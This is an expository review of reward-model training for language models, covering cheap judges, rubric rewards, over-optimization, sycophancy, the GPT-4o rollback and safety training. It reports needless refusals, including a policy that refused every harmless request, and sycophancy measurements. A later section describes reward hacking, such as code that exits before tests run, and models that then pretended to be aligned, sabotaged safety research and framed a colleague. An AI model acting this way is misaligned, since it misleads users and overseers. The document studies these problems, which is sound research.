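Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much errors in the reward matter. The more reassuring one is *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, in which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks with expert rubrics. They screened 52 judges and used 12 for training. They measured the results with three expensive models as reference judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

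The best low-cost judge was Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, the policy trained with Gemma scored on average only about 0.01 below a policy trained with the best judge for each test. Gemma captured 95% of the improvement that any judge achieved. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133.20 with Opus.

A judge's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict how well the policy trained with that judge would score. Plesner and colleagues used the F1 score to measure agreement, which is 1 when a judge passes exactly the same criteria as the reference. On the full medical test, GPT oss 20B agreed with the references more than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46.

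Very poor judges still did harm. Training with LFM2 24B as the judge, which had an F1 of 0.54 on the hard medical questions, left the smallest policy well below its starting score. More surprisingly, training with Qwen3 8B as the judge also led to scores below the starting point, even though its F1 of about 0.76 was the same as Gemma 4 26B's. In some of these runs, Qwen3 8B judged a policy that had started as a copy of itself. That is a warning for designs like DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's judge is far larger and learns to judge during training.

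Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how the policies turned out, and they ran no controlled repeats to measure the effect of chance. They also didn't train a policy with any of the three reference judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether an expensive judge would have produced a better policy.

### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the opposite kind of result. In it, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical prompts for 300 steps, using GRPO and the usual weighted-sum reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which the paper calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

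After training, the policy wrote about four times as much. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral to a doctor in the text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising a call to 911. Without a rubric, two judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

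The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria compensate for missing an important one. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to go to the hospital and 1 point for each of ten useful extras. An answer with the hospital advice and two extras scores 7/15 ≈ 0.47, while one with all ten extras but no hospital advice scores 10/15 ≈ 0.67. A small model may struggle to recognize an emergency but easily add a reminder to drink water.

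To test this explanation, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time:

| Version | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
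| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The last row is the paper's own method, ProRubric. It rewrites the criteria as two to five groups, each with a clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Having the judge give one overall score worked about as well, which fits the results of Gunjal and colleagues.

But none of these changes recovered even half of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum can't be the whole explanation. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, and its policy still wrote about three times as much as the untrained model. The paper cites an earlier study by Mahmoud and colleagues that found a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. Both explanations may be partly right, since a rubric that never mentions rambling doesn't penalize the policy for it.

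In medicine, SFT on good example answers scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than any of the RL versions. However, SFT on science lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the paper does not explain. A language model scored appropriateness in all of these tests, so clinicians might judge the medical loss to be larger or smaller.

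### Random and systematic errors

The two results are easier to reconcile if random errors and systematic errors have different effects. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong with probability ε, whatever the answer says. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r(x,y)]=(1-2\varepsilon)\,r(x,y)+c(x)$$

where r is the reward without errors and c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the expected gap between the answers that scored 0.8 and 0.6 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12. The better answer still has the higher expected reward, so training is noisier but on average moves in the same direction. Only at an error rate of 50% does the signal disappear. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on coding tasks, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of the test results lowered the final score by only about 1 point.

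A systematic error depends on something in the answer. If a judge adds 0.3 to any answer that sounds confident, a confident answer worth 0.6 beats a cautious one worth 0.8 every time. More samples don't correct this, so the policy learns to sound confident. An incomplete rubric has the same effect even if the judge gets every verdict right.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges about equally often on the hard medical questions but led to very different policies, so the number of errors can't be the only thing that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. Before training, the training-family judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, this happened on nearly half.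 Purely random errors would not become more common as the policy learned, although longer answers may also be harder to judge.

The explanation is incomplete because the cheap judges were real language models, so their errors weren't purely random but also reflected whatever biases such models have. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether their policies had learned to exploit those biases.

The two studies also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues scored their policies with the same kind of rubric used in training, which for the medical tasks corresponds to coverage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found that coverage rose. A policy that had learned to pad its answers could therefore have scored well in Plesner and colleagues' study, however good the reference judges were. Scoring their policies on the physicians' separate criteria would show whether training with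 a cheap judge can improve more than the rubric score.

Developers can look for systematic errors in a reward before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point. Under the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test had almost no effect under the weighted sum (+0.3) but lowered the reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric.

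## Detecting and limiting over-optimization

Training a policy to raise a reward model's score usually improves the answers at first. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Random error in the scores is the mildest cause of over-optimization. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus noise, and the two vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because picking high scores also picks lucky noise. Half of the gain in score is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) concludes that simple noise of this kind can't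 explain why quality eventually falls.

The more likely cause is that optimization takes the policy beyond the answers the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the labelers saw, and the extra words no longer help. A capable enough policy might also manipulate its reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned against extrapolating their results to models capable of it.

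### Measuring the curve

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

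Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward closely followed two formulas, one for best-of-n sampling and one for RL:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The number a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

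| d | KL divergence | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than the starting model's ordinary answers. For other values of a and b, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b.

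The RL curve has a similar hump but is much more spread out. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and on that plot RL peaked somewhat higher.

These formulas are fitted to data, not derived from theory. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite. A more serious limitation is that the experiment treats the gold model's labels as the truth. Real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, which adds a source of over-optimization that the curves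 don't include.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can withstand more optimization. In the RL experiments, *a* stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while *b* fell. In the best-of-n example, halving *b* to 0.125 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 4 to 16 and doubles the highest gain.

More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

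Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

If the KL budget K is much smaller than ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused. If K is much larger, the extra optimization gains nothing and risks doing harm. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising the KL budget by only about 2.3 (ln 10). Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 12%.

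Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and ln M itself explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which is right. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better. The same shape appeared when noise flipped about a third of the labels. The study only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the formula still needs testing on trained policies and with human labels.

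DPO over-optimizes too, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted them well. With a weak KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO.

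Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer who watches only these usual training statistics can train well past the peak.

### Long answers, hedging and flattery

Length is the easiest symptom of over-optimization to spot. Singhal and colleagues found that it accounted for much of PPO's reward gain. Gao and colleagues mention that in other work with InstructGPT's setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward depended more on length in their smallest model than in the larger ones, and they suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features.

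Hedging is harder to measure because a cautious answer is sometimes right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) includes hedging among the ways a model can implicitly go along with a user's mistake. In those cases, it is a mild form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five of the assistants it tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

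To see whether human feedback encourages this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

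The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and compared the scores the model gave them. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the user's error usually scored above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

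Optimizing against the reward model used to train Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both became more common during RL training. In a separate test, best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced the repetition of mistakes. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before RL began, so pre-training and SFT probably contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for mixed results like these. Optimization makes agreement with a false claim more common when the agreeing answers tend to score higher, and less common when they tend to score lower. Suppose that in the earlier example with rewards of 0 and 1, answer B flatters the user and answer A corrects them. Optimizing with β at 0.25 then raises the rate of flattery from 20% to 93%. If the rewards were swapped, the same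 optimization would nearly eliminate flattery.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor sycophantic answers. For each of a set of questions in which the user suggests something false, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those questions as n grew, and reduced it on the others.

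Newer measurements make human labelers look less responsible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They graded how far answers agreed with the user in three preference datasets, then subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed less from the share in which it agreed more:

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
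| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, since its voters favored agreement most when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries to study differences in values, showed almost no preference for agreement. This suggests that the choice of labelers and instructions matters a great deal.

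Sycophancy can also enter without any visible preference for it in the data. Olmo 3's sycophancy more than doubled during DPO, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found no blatant examples in the preference pairs. Agreement was slightly less common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time. Removing openly flattering answers would therefore not have solved the problem, which seems to come from small differences across many pairs.

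Some causes of inappropriate agreement have nothing to do with preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model had begun to flatter them. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

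The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

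Before release, the update went through several kinds of checks:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

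OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favorable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. It published a fuller account on May 2.

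That account is the company's own "early assessment". It doesn't report what happens when one of the changes is left out, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode also differs from the curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a model is increasingly optimized against a fixed reward, because OpenAI had changed the reward itself. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the answers at the time, so flattery that raised one measure would probably raise the other.

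### When cheating spreads to other behavior

A policy is reward hacking when it earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In coding tasks, for example, a program can exit before any test runs, and a badly designed checker will count that as a pass. A 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that reward hacking can lead to misaligned behavior beyond the tasks where it was learned.

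*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how Anthropic told models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through additional training on made-up documents, and then ran RL on coding tasks where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged safety research.

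Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy in that study. This method adds a statement to the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the misbehavior does not spread, plausibly because training now rewards something the instructions allow rather than breaking the rules.

Two groups have tried to reproduce these findings with open models. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, but the cheating did not consistently spread to other behavior. The most affected models in that setting misbehaved only about 4–6% of the time, averaged over several tests. Rates could be much higher on a single test, such as one where the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its role by framing a human colleague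 for breaking the rules. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the cheats from documents did this in 65% of trials. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, but they tested it with just one run per prompt on one small model.

Jose and Stastny got results closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and repeated each experiment five times. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Models trained with inoculation prompts also cheated, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. Fixing the loopholes in the coding tasks also prevented the increase in misalignment and, unlike inoculation, prevents the cheating.

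They then tried to inoculate a model in advance, using about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Afterward the model expressed that view consistently, even in debates designed to change its mind. But once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models with no inoculation, scoring 0.37–0.55 compared with 0.25–0.36. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn when cheating is rewarded.

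### How well the remedies work

Raising the KL penalty is the standard precaution, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping early. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, and a larger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and Lambert disagrees with it, holding that a larger penalty does reduce over-optimization at a given KL divergence.

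Early stopping is easy to implement, but the developer has to know when to stop. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its human comparisons in half and fit a reward model to each half. It then trained the policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This check detects errors that only one reward model makes, but not a bias shared by all the labelers, because both halves of the data contain it. DeepSeek took a simpler precaution with R1 and used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps.

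An ensemble applies the same idea during training by scoring each answer with several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Suppose three reward models give one answer 2, 2 and 8, and another answer 3, 3 and 3. The mean favors the first answer, 4 to 3, so a single faulty model can still mislead the policy. The lowest score favors the second answer, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favors the second answer, 3 to 0, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 8.

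Ensembles fail when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also take more memory and computation than a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes a way to estimate a single reward model's uncertainty with less of both.

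Correcting for length addresses only one form of over-optimization, because a policy that can no longer gain from length can exploit some other feature. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the model scored better in comparisons that adjusted for length. But it still over-optimized, perhaps even more than before, and at low KL divergence it did worse than ordinary DPO.

A penalty on agreement is similarly narrow. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps RLHF from increasing sycophancy. In the example where the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, the penalty is 1 point, which returns the rate of flattery to its original 20%. They did not test the penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which penalizing agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The penalty depends on a program that detects when an answer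 endorses a false claim, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes as well.

Refreshing the reward model goes further, because it corrects errors on the answers the policy is writing now. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds with a new reward model each time cover a total distance d, the gold reward is

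$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, one round gives a gain of about 5.0, while four rounds of distance 5 give about 12.0, because each new round starts on the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it must fail for large k, since it predicts that the gain can grow without limit. Anthropic's experiment with refreshed comparisons supports the general idea, but new comparisons from the same kind of labeler will contain the same biases.

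Developers therefore also need human checks that play no part in the reward, and the choice of checkers matters. When Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a flattering answer and a helpful correction, most chose the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access or fact-checking tools, so experts with time to look things up should do better. At OpenAI, a few experienced testers noticed that something seemed wrong with the GPT-4o update, although the A/B results looked good. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B results are good.

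## Training for safety without needless refusals

Safety training can leave a model willing to help with harmful requests, or make it refuse harmless ones, which is known as over-refusal. Over-refusal often happens because a request's wording resembles something dangerous, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer, so a safety score means little without the over-refusal rate.

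A single comparison label makes both failures more likely. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer follows the request in an orderly way and is more helpful, while the other refuses, mentions the legal risks and is safer. A labeler who can record only one preference has to decide which quality matters more, and the reward model is trained on that choice without the reason for it.

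If labelers usually favor refusals, the reward model may score refusals highly even when the request is harmless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message.

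*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case at OpenAI. Experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety-related prompt, and the first policy trained on their ratings refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding refusals marked as bad answers for all the harmless prompts.

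### Separate reward models in Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a single reward model would have to both pick the better answer and tell hostile prompts from ordinary ones. The separation also let Meta give annotators different instructions for each task.

On pairs where annotators had a strong preference, the two reward models chose correctly at these rates:

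| Reward model | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 94.3% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 89.9% | 80.7% |

The helpfulness model scored safety nearly as accurately as the safety model did, but the safety model scored helpfulness poorly. A policy trained only on the safety score would therefore get little guidance on which of two safe answers is more useful. These reward-model figures don't show how often the finished chat model gave harmful answers or refused harmless requests.

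In 35% of the safety pairs, both answers were unsafe, so annotators could mark the less harmful one but the pair contained no example of a safe answer. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer safer answers. The exclusion may have removed cases where the safe answer was too cautious to be useful.

### A limit on harm in Safe RLHF

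With two scores, a developer still has to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm. Dai and colleagues at Peking University instead set a limit on harm and let training find the weight on the harm score that keeps the policy within that limit.

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

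The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Rankings alone can't show where harm begins, because adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Training then solves

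$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right]+d\le 0$$

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the policy maximizes R − λC, and the software adjusts the weight λ during training. It raises λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it once the policy is within the limit.

Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 2.5 and the refusal scores 1. At λ = 2, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 4. If the policy gives too many harmful answers, λ rises until refusing scores higher. Once the policy is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

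Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and used researchers' attacks on the model to find new prompts for the second and third rounds. Crowdworkers rated 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo scores were 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the adjustable weight also did better than seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The rise in helpfulness makes it unlikely that the model just refused more, but the main results don't include an over-refusal rate.

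Because the limit applies to the average cost, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is within a limit of zero. The cost model also misclassified about one answer in seven in the last round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to respect the limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that its algorithms converge, but convergence doesn't correct wrong labels.

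### Written principles in Constitutional AI

Anthropic wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it. It also wanted to stop relying on human labels of harm, since nobody can read tens of thousands of private labels and work out what they teach. Constitutional AI replaces those labels with a list of about ten written principles. It has a supervised stage and an RL stage:

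1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm.
2. The model criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It can repeat this several times with other principles.
3. Anthropic fine-tunes a pre-trained model on the final rewrites.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle.
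5. Anthropic combines these AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness, fits a reward model to them and trains the policy against it.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The first answer recommends an app. The critique is that breaking into the wifi invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal, and the rewritten answer advises against it for those reasons.

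Crowdworkers preferred the result to assistants trained with human labels of harm, and rated it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Part of that advantage may come from the evaluation instructions, which told crowdworkers to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the other assistants had learned from people who rewarded evasion. The main results are relative Elo scores, which don't show how often the assistants gave harmful answers or refused harmless requests.

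Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" also leaves the definition of harm to the model. Mu and colleagues argue that a deployed product needs much more detailed policies about what to refuse and how.

### Graded rules in OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's rule-based rewards break a detailed policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" or "provides at least part of what the user requested". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then rank combinations of these statements for each kind of request. If a request should be refused, a brief, polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental one lower, and an answer with forbidden content lowest. If the request is harmless, any refusal ranks low.

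The total reward for a prompt p and answer c is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\mathrm{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φ_i are mainly the statements' probabilities, and the w_i are weights. OpenAI fits the weights on model-written answers of known rank, using a loss that reaches zero only when the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the reward model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. The rules then have to favor the refusal by 2.5. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in minutes.

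Mu and colleagues compared this with training on helpfulness data alone and with adding human safety labels, after correcting the imbalance that had made the first policy refuse everything. The table shows the percentage of errors of each kind:

| Training | Unsafe (human graders) | Over-refusal (human graders) | Unsafe (WildChat) | Over-refusal (XSTest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4 | 1.9 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
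| With human safety labels | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The WildChat prompts are unsafe requests from real ChatGPT conversations, and XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The policy trained with human labels was the safest on both tests, so using rules made the model somewhat less safe but led to far fewer needless refusals. Changing the ratio of prompts that should be refused to prompts that should be answered also reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Some of the difference between the last two rows may therefore come from the settings of each run.

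Rules are easier to correct than labels. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Fixing this can mean collecting new human labels, while a developer can rewrite a rule and apply it to every answer. Rule-based rewards needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which OpenAI used to tune the grader's prompts.

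They need a capable grader. The largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. They also work only for behavior that developers can describe in simple statements. A rule can forbid slang in an essay, but coherence is much harder to break down into rules, so OpenAI still used a reward model for general quality.

### Reasoning from the policy in deliberative alignment

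In the methods so far, the policy sees only examples and scores, and has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of the rules:

1. It trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt and had a model reason about the policy before answering.
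3. It discarded poor answers, removed the policy from the prompt and fine-tuned the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model learned to recall the policy without seeing it.
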